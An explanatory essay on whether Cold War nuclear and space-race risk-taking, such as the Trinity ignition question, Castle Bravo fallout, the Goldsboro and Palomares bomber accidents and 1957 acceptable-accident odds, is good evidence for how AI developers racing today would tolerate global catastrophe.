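# Local accident risk and global catastrophe in Cold War analogies for the AI race

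## The analogy, the objection and how to sort the cases

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons and send people into space, and both governments took grave risks to stay ahead. The earlier race for the first atomic bomb, which the United States entered during the Second World War for fear of a German one, had followed the same pattern. Companies and governments now compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and people who fear that these competitors will gamble with civilization often cite those earlier races as evidence. Critics answer that most of the old risks fell on test crews, bystanders or at most a region, so they show little about anyone's willingness to endanger humanity. Much of the disagreement is about what particular people knew and did in particular years, and the historical record can help answer that.

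### The comparison in use

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development across the whole frontier. The letter's site listed 1,171 signatories, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. On 30 July, Axios reported more than 1,200 in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

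Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, was a signatory who added a comment in a personal capacity. Zhao thought that the American companies could coordinate among themselves, perhaps easily, and that an arms race with China was the larger danger. Zhao wrote that scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran the test detonation anyway. Zhao feared that competitors in a future contest between states would likewise take "terribly excessive safety risks", and that the results could include the destruction of key infrastructure or the general disempowerment of humanity.

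Axios summarised this as a warning about governments, but Zhao wrote of "actors", which includes companies. The difference matters because the Manhattan Project answered to a single government at war, while most AI developers are private firms.

Other signatories made nuclear comparisons about the technology itself. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, likened the point at which AI systems build better AI systems to a runaway chain reaction. Will Yager of Anthropic likened AI to splitting the atom, with its mixture of benefit and danger. Zhao's comparison amounts to a prediction of how the people in charge of the technology will behave, so it needs support from what people in charge have done before.

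Zhao picked an unusual case for that purpose, because very few projects have led their own scientists to ask whether the work might end life on Earth. The physicists feared that nitrogen in the air might undergo nuclear fusion, which does not involve burning oxygen. The case is also contested, because they later disagreed about whether any real chance of this reaction had remained.

Scholars draw on the same history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, describes work that borrows from nuclear arms races to model competition in AI, and a study of the space race by Barnhart that stresses the pull of national prestige. One of the papers it covers puts several Cold War dangers next to each other on its opening page. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, begin with the fear of igniting the atmosphere and with Trinity, the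 first atomic bomb test, which the physicists carried out in July 1945 although, on this account, some worry had persisted until the day. In the next paragraph come American cyberweapons that criminals stole and used, pathogens that escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and early-warning systems that falsely reported a nuclear attack. (The full text is a preliminary draft; the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, hosts a public abstract.)

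The list serves the three political scientists' purpose, which is to motivate a mathematical model of rivals who trade safety against speed. In every example, a state's search for advantage exposed outsiders to danger. But as evidence of how much danger states will tolerate, the list mixes harms of very different sizes. A stolen hacking tool can shut down hospitals. Anthrax that leaks from a laboratory can kill people downwind but rarely spreads from person to person, whereas smallpox could travel around the world. A false alarm could have started a nuclear war, and a burning atmosphere would have killed everyone. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* also gives "inadvertent crisis escalation" and "uncontrolled proliferation" as examples of shared risk, and the harm from either could be almost any size.

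Rivalry also explains some of these decisions better than others. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to build and use the bomb partly to fear of a German weapon. That fear explains the programme better than it explains the test, which took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

### The objection

Set out as an argument, the critics' reply has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the precedents put only crews, bystanders or regions at risk.
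2. Tolerance of small harms does not show tolerance of large ones.
3. The precedents are therefore poor evidence about how much civilization-scale risk anyone would accept.

The claim that most precedents were limited in scale is plausible for spaceflight, where accidents such as the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 killed crews but left the public unharmed. It also seems to hold for the fallout from American bomb tests and for the many accidents with nuclear weapons in storage or in transit. Four episodes are evidence against it: the ignition question at Los Alamos, NASA's quarantine in case Apollo astronauts brought back lunar microbes, Soviet work with smallpox, and the decades in which both superpowers kept nuclear forces ready to launch. Whether these exceptions hold up matters more than the number of cases on each side, because if even one government knowingly ran an appreciable risk of ending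 civilization, that would outweigh the deaths of many test pilots.

A decider's *risk tolerance* is the highest probability of a given harm at which they will still go ahead, so it can differ from one harm to another. Suppose a space agency accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a crew of three, an expected loss of 0.03 lives. If it held to the same expected loss with eight billion lives at stake, it would accept a chance of at most about four in a trillion. Someone who saw only its launches could not tell it from a reckless agency that would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of any harm.

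Critics can also argue that decision-makers might take more care when a risk threatens them personally. Officials who approve a launch do not ride in the capsule, and the generals who set safety standards for bombs mostly live elsewhere, but a global catastrophe would reach them and their families. However, a competitor who takes a global risk bears only a small part of the possible harm and may collect most of the prize. Stafford and colleagues cite a long line of research in which competition and harm to outsiders together lead to more risk-taking.

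*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the view that competition makes development unsafe. Participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development while racing an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move and to their own position in the race, and those who were behind chose Unsafe more often. The paper concludes that safety may fail because competition changes what a risk is worth, as well as because people underestimate the risk. If so, the same pressure might operate whatever the size of the harm. But nobody in an experiment stands to lose a civilization, so the finding can't refute the premise that the size of the harm matters.

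Better evidence on risk tolerance would come from decision-makers who wrote down the odds they would accept for harms of different sizes. American military planners did this for accidental nuclear explosions, and Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the Manhattan Project, reportedly did it for the end of the world. AI developers' statements and actions on global risk bear even more directly on the premise, because the analogy is supposed to predict their conduct.

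This conclusion needs two cautions. First, if small risks are not evidence about large ones, they are no grounds for reassurance either. A government that was careless with its test crews might or might not have been careless with the world. Second, the record comes from a world that survived. If one of the larger gambles had gone wrong, few people or none would be around to study it. Because of this *survivorship bias* (judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be seen), a run of good outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

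### Scale, and what the deciders knew

Much of the confusion goes away once we rank the cases by how harmful their worst credible outcomes are, regardless of what actually happened.

| Term | Worst credible outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local risk | Harm to a crew, a site or the people near it | Loss of a spacecraft's crew |
| Regional risk | Harm to a province, a country or several countries, while the rest of the world carries on | The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, whose fallout crossed borders |
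| Global catastrophe | Death of a large share of humanity, or the end of organized society across most of the world | An all-out nuclear war between the superpowers |
| Extinction risk (the extreme part of global catastrophic risk) | Nobody survives | Ignition of the atmosphere |

The two outcomes Zhao fears belong on different rows. The loss of key infrastructure in one country would be a regional disaster. The disempowerment of humanity would be a global catastrophe if it ended organized human society, though most people might instead live on in some comfort without any say over their future, an outcome with no close parallel in the historical cases.

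Whether an outcome is "credible" also depends on whose beliefs count, and for judging willingness to gamble, the deciders' beliefs at the time matter more than the physics as we now understand it. Physicists today may be sure that a fission bomb cannot ignite the air, in which case Trinity carried no extinction risk. But a scientist in 1945 who thought there was some chance of it and still favoured the test revealed something about his tolerance for that risk. Some projects are also more dangerous than anyone running them believes.

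Risks of any scale can therefore also be divided into accepted and unrecognized ones. An *accepted risk* is one that decision-makers knew about, weighed and chose to run. For example, President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. Stafford and colleagues, relying on the journalist Eric Schlosser, write that he did so knowing that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a war. An *unrecognized risk* is one that people run without knowing about it or without grasping its size. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, ran such a risk, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

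Only knowingly accepted risks are direct evidence that people are willing to tolerate risk. Unrecognized risks are evidence of poor foresight, which calls for different remedies. An AI developer could cause a catastrophe in either way. Castle Bravo is a fair example of how experts can badly misjudge a new technology, but it is the wrong sort of case for showing that governments will knowingly risk millions of lives.

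False missile alarms involve both accident and deliberate risk-taking. An alarm is a *near miss*, an event that could have led to disaster but did not, and nobody chose to have one. But governments did choose to keep missiles ready to fire within minutes, knowing that warning systems make mistakes. That choice shows their tolerance for risk, and the alarms help researchers estimate how dangerous the choice was.

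### Five questions for every case

Five questions separate the strong precedents from the weak ones:

1. Whom could the worst outcome have harmed?
2. What did the deciders know?
3. What probability did they estimate, or what limit did they set?
4. Whom did they tell?
5. What did they give up for safety?

What the deciders knew includes what they believed about their rivals. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager 2024) explains that an actor who overestimates a rival's capability may put too much into its own and so raise the danger for everyone. Some of its illustrations come from the race for the first atomic bomb. The question about sacrifice matters because anyone can claim to be cautious. Deciders who delay a project, pay for a safer design or accept a less capable weapon show others how much they value safety, and so do those who refuse to fit a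 lock to a warhead because it might slow them down in a war.

The questions apply equally well to projects that had no enemy to beat, and these provide a comparison for the Cold War cases. One is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, an essay on five such episodes, describes how press reports in 1999 raised the possibility that the machine would destroy the planet. The laboratory's director asked a panel of physicists to investigate. The worst outcome was extinction, most plausibly through "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. The panel had good theoretical reasons to dismiss the danger, as well as evidence from the Moon, which has survived constant bombardment by cosmic rays.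 The panel used the Moon's survival to derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster, which ranged from one in a hundred thousand to two in a hundred billion depending on the assumptions.

It was harder to say whether such a bound was low enough. The first version of the panel's report described a comfortable margin of error, but in the final version the panel declined to name any acceptable limit. A separate group, whose report CERN published, arrived at a bound of two in a hundred million and called it safe. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that, with some six billion people alive, this amounted to 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would permit an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. Working from accepted standards for radiation hazards, he proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion per year, and a far stricter one if future generations counted. The critics' second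 premise leaves room for tolerating less risk as the potential harm grows, and Kent's proposal turns that into a rule. On openness, the laboratory published its assessment, though apparently only because newspapers had already covered the issue. AI Impacts doesn't mention the laboratory giving anything up, and the collider began operating in 2000.

Biologists who had learned to combine the DNA of different organisms gave up more. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a halt to certain experiments, fearing that altered bacteria would escape and spread disease. Researchers observed the halt even though they disagreed about the danger and nobody could measure it. The next year, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to let most of the work resume under strict guidelines but ruled out the most hazardous experiments. Berg said decades later that they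 had overestimated the risks but had been right to be prudent, since they had no data to go on.

The answers are less complete for the Manhattan Project. AI Impacts found only one documented attempt to set a limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. That limit, Compton's three chances in a million, comes from a conversation that the novelist Pearl S. Buck published in 1959. The public did not know about the risk until many years after the test.

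## Nuclear tests and the people downwind: Trinity and Castle Bravo

Critics of the nuclear analogy usually have harms like fallout in mind. A nuclear explosion close to the ground sucks up soil or coral and coats it with radioactive material, which the wind carries before it falls. This mainly endangers test crews and people who live downwind. The United States had this problem at its first nuclear test, Trinity, and again nine years later at its largest, Castle Bravo.

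### Trinity

Before the Trinity test of July 1945, two of the scientists preparing it, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that radioactive dust might fall on inhabited land. The army kept soldiers and vehicles ready to evacuate people if radiation readings climbed too high. But it gave residents no warning because the test was secret, and it evacuated nobody afterwards. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) quotes a finding that exposure rates in public areas reached 10,000 times the level now allowed. The National Security Archive traces this finding to a 2010 study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The study had too little data to reach firm conclusions about health effects.

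Officials had little incentive to find out more. *National Cancer Institute Continues Federal Government's False Narrative about Trinity Test*, an article by the campaign group Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety, quotes Louis Hempelmann, who ran the health group at Los Alamos. He thought some people had probably been over-exposed but that neither side could prove it, and said "we just assumed that we got away with it".

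Seventy-five years later, the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had caused or would cause several hundred cancers (between 290 and 1,000), mostly of the thyroid, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Associated Press reported that nobody can know the true number because there are no comprehensive data for the first decades. The campaigners reject the institute's work as another official understatement.

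Traces of Trinity's fallout spread far beyond the areas that received serious doses. In *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2023) combined test data with a weather model and calculated that the fallout reached 46 states within ten days. But the institute's dose estimates put the significant exposures in small areas just north-east of the site. Trinity's victims had no prospect of federal compensation until 2025, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trinity's Legacy Still Shapes Our World* (2025).

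### What the planners of Castle Bravo expected

In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device that an aircraft could carry, with a yield of about half a megaton (equivalent to 500,000 tons of TNT). The United States had exploded a much larger device, Mike, in November 1952, but it filled a three-storey building. The US government wanted a usable bomb as soon as possible, and Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, was the crucial experiment. In *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) reconstruct the test from the records of the military and scientific task force that ran it. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the device, and Ristvet at a Pentagon agency. They try to correct what they regard as legends about the test, usually in the task force's favour, but they also report several of its failures.

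The planners had been more careful with Mike. They put the people of the nearest inhabited atoll on a ship and took their own staff off the test atoll. Scientists also studied whether the explosion could shake loose an underwater slope and start a tsunami, and whether its dust could cool the whole Earth. Oceanographers could not rule out a destructive wave, but participants at a special meeting judged the chance of a landslide too small to justify any major change to the test. An Air Force officer and an astronomer found no appreciable chance of a change in climate, and the test then went ahead.

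The Mike test yielded 10.4 megatons, but monitors could account for only about 5 per cent of its debris. Planners took the failure to find the rest as a sign that very large bombs were less of a fallout problem than they had feared. Largely for this reason, but also because budgets were tight, they decided to make every effort to avoid precautionary evacuations of islanders during the Castle series.

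Bravo's designers also underestimated its yield, predicting five to six megatons when the bomb produced fifteen, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, a short history of the test. The fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium, another fusion fuel, when a neutron hits it. The designers assumed the rest, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing, but the fastest neutrons split it too. Each split made more tritium and released another neutron, so the reaction went much further than they had calculated.

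The risk at Bravo was better recognized than this suggests. Los Alamos had also calculated a maximum possible yield of about 15 megatons, and on 18 February it cabled the task force's scientific leaders that this figure "should be allowed for in safety considerations". Although the designers had missed the reaction, the people responsible for safety had planned for an explosion of that size. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield, because a later seven-megaton shot, Union, also made an enormous cloud. Their figures leave some room for doubt, since Union's cloud was 45 miles across after ten minutes and Bravo's was 75.

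The worse mistake was about where the debris would go. The task force expected the top of the cloud to enter the stratosphere, the calm upper layer of the atmosphere, where small particles can stay for months. It assumed that whatever came down from there would be too dispersed and too weakly radioactive to hurt anyone, so it modelled the dangerous debris as a column 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. It then added safety margins, such as counting fallout for twelve hours instead of the usual six. But the explosion carried millions of tons of pulverised coral into a cloud that spread to around a hundred miles across, and the heavier grains fell out within hours. The margins didn't help because the task force had applied them to the column and left out fallout from the much wider cloud above it.

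### The decision to fire

At midnight, less than seven hours before the shot, the task force commander, Major General Percy Clarkson, and the scientific director, Alvin Graves, heard the last full weather briefing. The forecast was for light and variable winds between 5,000 and 15,000 feet. The forecasters pessimistically assumed a ten-knot wind from the west, and the resulting plot pointed towards Rongelap and Rongerik, two atolls to the east. Those present discussed Rongelap by name. They concluded that no fallout should arrive there, since it would take 12 to 15 hours to reach the atoll, and let the countdown continue.

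Historians disagree about how reckless the decision to go ahead with Castle Bravo was. The Nuclear Museum writes that Clarkson and Graves proceeded despite an increased risk to inhabited islands. Jonathan Weisgall, a lawyer and historian of the Bikini tests, told Congress in 1994 that the winds at 20,000 feet were blowing towards Rongelap. An official summary, *BRAVO EVENT*, records westerly winds as low as 7,000 feet, although they do not ordinarily occur below 15,000 feet. Critics also say that the task force had no wind data for the highest part of the expected cloud.

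Kunkle and Ristvet reply that the low-altitude winds did not matter, because particles falling through them would have drifted at most 20 miles east before the trade winds carried them back. They say the fallout on Rongelap came from the top of the cloud, which passed to the north. They also reject the public explanation from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the wind had shifted. The task force's weather officers protested that their forecast had been about right.

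Kunkle and Ristvet have the better evidence on the physical cause of the fallout, including photographs of the cloud, but that evidence does not settle what risk officials accepted. In 1953 the head of the health division at Los Alamos had written that there could "never be any positive assurance" that debris would miss inhabited islands. The task force had set aside ships for an emergency evacuation and stationed an interpreter at Kwajalein, the nearest large base. It therefore knew that it might contaminate an atoll, though not that the dose could be life-threatening, and it accepted that chance rather than move people in advance.

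Some Marshallese go further and allege that the exposure was a deliberate experiment. The Marshallese politician Tony de Brum pointed to a planning document dated November 1953 that lists a medical study of people exposed to fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet found that clerks had added the entry to the document in April 1954, after the accident, and that no earlier plan mentions such a study.

### The people under the cloud

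The nine men who fired the device were in a concrete bunker on the far side of Bikini Atoll. Radiation outside rose so high that they had to shelter in the bunker's best-protected room until helicopters could fetch them late that afternoon. On Rongelap, powder began to fall at about ten in the morning, whitening people's hair and sticking to their skin. The local health practitioner, Jabwe, guessed what it was and closed the wells.

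Help came slowly. At 2.50 p.m. an automatic monitor on Rongerik went off its scale, but a search aircraft reported no contamination in the area. Commanders ordered two urgent surveys that evening, but both orders sat in the flagship's radio room for about twelve hours. Only days later did commanders learn that the search aircraft had never flown over the area. Kunkle and Ristvet give the following times and doses, measured in roentgens, a unit of radiation exposure. The task force's normal limit for its own personnel was 3.9 roentgens.

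| Group | People | Evacuation complete | Estimated external dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US servicemen on Rongerik | 28 | 34 hours after the shot | 78 roentgens |
| Rongelap Island | 64 | 53 hours | 130 roentgens |
| Rongelap fishing party at Ailinginae Atoll | 18 | 59 hours | 80 roentgens |
| Utirik | 154 | 78 hours | 17 roentgens |
| Ailuk | about 400 | Never evacuated | 13 roentgens |

Many of the Rongelap people suffered nausea, skin burns and hair loss, and their blood counts fell. None died in the following weeks, but Kunkle and Ristvet say it is "clear beyond doubt" that the fallout damaged their health, especially the children's. Doctors advised that they receive no more radiation for at least twelve years, but the authorities took them home after three years, to an island with about eight times the natural background radiation.

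Ailuk is the best evidence that commanders knowingly accepted a risk to islanders. By the second evening they had a reading from the atoll and expected a lifetime dose of just under 20 roentgens, five times their own limit. Two ships that could have carried everyone later became available, but the commanders left the islanders where they were, reasoning that such a dose would not make anyone ill. They may also have feared that people would die in the surf during a rushed evacuation, as nearly happened at Utirik.

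The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard, was about 85 miles from the explosion and outside the official danger area when ash fell on it. Search aircraft had missed it. The whole crew fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American doctors blamed the treatment, which had included dozens of transfusions and seems to have given many of the crew hepatitis. Even if the Americans were right, he needed the treatment only because of the fallout.

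### A small harm to everyone

The finest debris stayed aloft and eventually came down all over the world. American officials knew this before Bravo, because in 1953 scientists had begun to trace radioactive strontium, which collects in growing bones. One adviser, Willard Libby, thought it better to fire bombs over reefs, where heavy coral would bring the radioactivity down nearby, than over deep water, where more of it might spread around the world. After becoming a commissioner, he had sand loaded onto the test barges for the same purpose. Kunkle and Ristvet say the sand made no perceptible difference, but Libby was prepared to increase local harm to reduce global harm.

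Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, calculated in 1958 that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill about 10,000 people across the world over thousands of years. At that rate Bravo alone would cause about 150,000 deaths, hundreds of times the number of people on the contaminated atolls. The American chemist Linus Pauling, who also counted deaths among children not yet conceived, put the toll from all the tests in the millions. In 1991, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimated the toll at about 2.4 million cancer deaths. All these figures assume that risk is proportional to dose, even at the smallest doses. Nobody can check that assumption by counting victims, because they couldn't be distinguished from the far greater number of people who die of cancer anyway.

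Public alarm about fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* calls Bravo the catalyst for serious consideration of a ban. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and all three countries continued them. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

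Worldwide fallout could be seen as the global gamble that critics say is missing from the record, because it reached everyone and governments kept testing after scientists had told them it would kill people. If we take Sakharov's rate at face value, Bravo's fallout would cause about 150,000 deaths. About 2.7 billion people were alive in 1954, so a one-in-18,000 chance of killing everyone would have had the same expected death toll. That chance is roughly eighteen times the limit that Compton reportedly set for the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

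Anyone who counts only expected deaths, as Kent did in his objection to the collider, has to treat fallout and an all-or-nothing gamble with the same expected death toll as equally bad. But if fallout kills 150,000 people over many generations, their families, countries and descendants carry on. Scientists can measure the strontium and persuade governments to stop testing, and because each test adds to the harm, stopping late still saves lives. An all-or-nothing gamble will almost certainly do no damage, so the gambler learns nothing from it. If it does go wrong, it is too late to stop, and no later generation will exist.

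Causing worldwide fallout was also easier on the conscience than risking the end of the world would be. Because nobody could identify the victims of the fallout, officials could believe that there were none. Their conduct shows that they were willing to impose a thinly spread harm that they could dispute or deny. Nobody could dispute or deny the harm of the world ending, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the same officials would have risked it.

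### The five questions applied

The worst outcome Bravo's planners could credibly have foreseen was regional. They knew fallout might reach people but misunderstood how, and the surviving records suggest that nobody wrote down a probability of contaminating an atoll. Their orders forbade any health hazard to populated islands, but they had no agreed dose at which to evacuate civilians, and the 3.9-roentgen limit applied to their own staff.

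The leaders of Rongelap learned in February that tests would take place at Bikini that year, but nobody explained what to do if ash fell. Residents in New Mexico had not even been told that there would be a test.

The planners made some sacrifices for safety. They waited for suitable winds, and they fired four of the six Castle shots from barges, partly to reduce local fallout. But they built Bravo on the reef, where it would throw up more coral, because their instruments needed solid ground. They had also considered dropping the devices from aircraft, which would have greatly reduced the fallout. They decided against it partly because they would have lost measurements and partly because the bombers would have had to take off near Honolulu with devices that lacked the usual safety features. After Bravo succeeded, Graves and his deputy cancelled the test of a finished device that might have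 given the largest American explosion ever, because Bravo had made its design obsolete and they saw too little reason to set it off.

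## Nuclear weapons accidents and the odds the military called acceptable

American military planners set odds they would accept for an accidental nuclear explosion, though the planners of Castle Bravo seem never to have written down a probability of contaminating an atoll. The military needed such figures because, from the late 1950s, it kept thousands of complete hydrogen and atomic bombs close to readiness and carried some of them on flights.

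### Why armed bombers stayed in the air

Bombers parked on a runway are easy to destroy. If a surprise attack could wipe out the Strategic Air Command, which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers, the United States might be unable to retaliate, and Soviet leaders might be tempted to strike first. Bombers already flying with their weapons aboard would survive. A 1958 paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, published with the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), therefore required part of the command to stay "on continual alert status fully armed". The resulting flights, known as airborne alert, continued until 1968.

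A change in bomb design made these flights more dangerous. In early bombs, the plutonium or enriched uranium came in a separate capsule, which the crew inserted only when they might need the weapon. A crash without the capsule inserted could set off the bomb's conventional explosives but not a nuclear explosion. The newer "sealed-pit" weapons had the nuclear material built in. They were quicker to use and could go on missiles, but their safety depended on switches.

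In August 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that, with proper controls, the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had warned that year of a smaller danger, that a crash could set off a weapon's conventional explosives and scatter plutonium, which might force an evacuation. Two later crashes of bombers on airborne alert contaminated land or ice in this way.

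### Four accidents

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. Three of the crew died, according to a roadside marker quoted in Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*. The twisting aircraft pulled the safety pins out of the first bomb, which then went through the steps of a deliberate drop. Its batteries came on, its parachute opened, and when it hit the ground an impact switch sent the signal to fire. A single switch, still set to "safe", blocked the signal. The second bomb's parachute failed, so it missed a step in the arming sequence. The impact turned its safety switch to "armed" but also wrecked the switch's contacts.

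People have argued ever since about how close the first bomb came to detonating. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, reviewed the accident in 1969. He wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe (KVPR, 2013). The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had said in 1963 that the country escaped "by the slightest margin of chance". On the other side, the historian Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a concession in an internal Sandia film that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed".

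According to the same film, switches of this type had operated by accident in some 30 incidents, which makes the reassuring view hard to accept. A 28-volt current was enough to move the switch to "armed". Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that loose or shorted wires could supply that current, and a bomber breaking up in mid-air has many such wires. Jones concluded that this model of bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

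An explosion would have been a regional disaster. NTI's *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* describes lethal fallout over Baltimore, Philadelphia and New York, and an evacuation of Washington. The disaster is smaller in Wellerstein's model, with fatal fallout across nearly a thousand square miles. Asked about the level the model showed for Washington, he said people there should stay indoors when the fallout arrived.

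On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with the tanker refuelling it above Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast. Seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died. The conventional explosives went off in two of the four hydrogen bombs, according to Weaver (the National Security Archive says three), and scattered plutonium over the area. The safety devices prevented a nuclear explosion. American crews removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation, and divers took until April to recover one bomb from the sea. Spain's government had asked the Americans to avoid discussing the nuclear side of the accident, so during the search Air Force press officers told journalists that "the thing that is not a bomb" was still missing.

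Two years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice while trying to land at Thule Air Base in Greenland, a few miles away. One of the seven crew died. The crash and fire destroyed all four hydrogen bombs and spread radioactive debris across the ice, but again there was no nuclear explosion. The clean-up took four months, and crews shipped about 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow, water and wreckage to the United States.

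The fourth accident began in September 1980, when a repairman in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. The socket fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank on a Titan II missile. Eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one person and seriously injuring others. The blast threw the nine-megaton warhead into a ditch about 200 yards away. The warhead did not detonate or leak radioactive material.

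### The odds in writing

In 1955 the Army's Office of Special Weapons Development tried to estimate how many accidental nuclear explosions the country could tolerate. Its analysts took the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years and matched each to the size of bomb that would have done similar damage. They plotted how often disasters of each size had happened. They reasoned that since the nation had survived those disasters, it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. They proposed peacetime limits of about a tenth of that rate.

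Their figures survive in a later study, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957). The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman transcribed the peacetime limits, which cover all American weapons in each class.

| Yield of the weapon | Acceptable accidental explosions per year | Equivalent to one every |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
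| 1 to 10 megatons | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | 0.0003 | 3,300 years |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 0.008 | 125 years |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 0.05 | 20 years |

Added together, the limits allow about 0.06 accidental nuclear explosions a year, or one every 17 years, most of them from the smallest warheads. Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013), which brought the study to public attention, gives the limits as 1 in 100,000 per year for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* traces these figures to the rows for weapons over 10 megatons and weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons. The limit for a bomb like those at Goldsboro is 1 in 20,000.

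The planners' tolerance fell steeply as the harm grew. A 10-megaton bomb has 10,000 times the yield of a one-kiloton bomb and devastates roughly 460 times the area, and the Army's limit for the larger class was 800 times stricter. The planners therefore kept the expected damage roughly constant or reduced it a little. This supports the critics' premise that tolerance of small harms does not show tolerance of large ones, at least for officials who did the calculation.

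Hellman thinks the calculation was sloppy. He assumes that the Army accepted as many deaths from nuclear accidents as from natural disasters, about 500 a year. On that assumption, a limit of 1 in 100,000 implies that one very large bomb would kill 50 million Americans, which he calls ridiculous. But he overlooks the tenfold reduction for peacetime, which lowers the implied toll to about five million.

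He also applies the method to nuclear war, although the Army had applied its formula only to accidental explosions. If an all-out war killed 100 million Americans, the acceptable risk would be 1 in 200,000 per year, or 1 in two million with the peacetime reduction. Most people he asks guess that nuclear deterrence will last about a century before it fails, which suggests a risk thousands of times higher than the acceptable level.

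The 1957 study turned the Army's rates into limits for individual weapons, assuming that each would spend ten years in the stockpile. For a stored weapon with a yield above one kiloton, the limit was a 1-in-10-million chance of accidental detonation over those ten years. For weapons ready for use, including those aboard aircraft, the limit was 1 in 50,000 above ten kilotons and 1 in 10,000 below. The study based these looser limits on the Army's wartime rates, about ten times the peacetime ones, on the grounds that a country that wants to be able to retaliate "must accept some degree of risk".

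To see what this means for a whole stockpile, take 10,000 weapons, all above ten kilotons, and follow the study in assuming that a tenth of them are ready for use:

- Ready weapons: 1,000 × 1/50,000 ÷ 10 years = 1 in 500 per year.
- Stored weapons: 9,000 × 1/10,000,000 ÷ 10 years = about 1 in 11,000 per year.

Nearly all the permitted risk comes from readiness. For weapons of one to ten kilotons, the study calculated a 78 per cent chance of getting through ten years without an accidental explosion, or a 22 per cent chance of at least one, and called the underlying limit acceptable.

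Weaver, relying on Schlosser, gives a similar one-in-five figure for hydrogen bombs loaded on aircraft, and 100 per cent for atomic bombs. The study's tables do not support these figures. They put the ten-year risk from ready weapons above one megaton at about 1 per cent or less. The near-certainty of an explosion comes from an intermediate calculation for warheads below one kiloton, which the study's author rejected as too dangerous.

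The Special Weapons Project circulated the study for discussion but did not formally endorse it, so its limits were a staff analyst's rather than the government's. However, the formal requirements for new weapons that he surveyed already included similar numbers, such as 1 in 50,000. Yet as late as 1966, the year of the Palomares accident, the military's public statements described the chances of an accidental nuclear explosion as so remote "that they can be ruled out completely".

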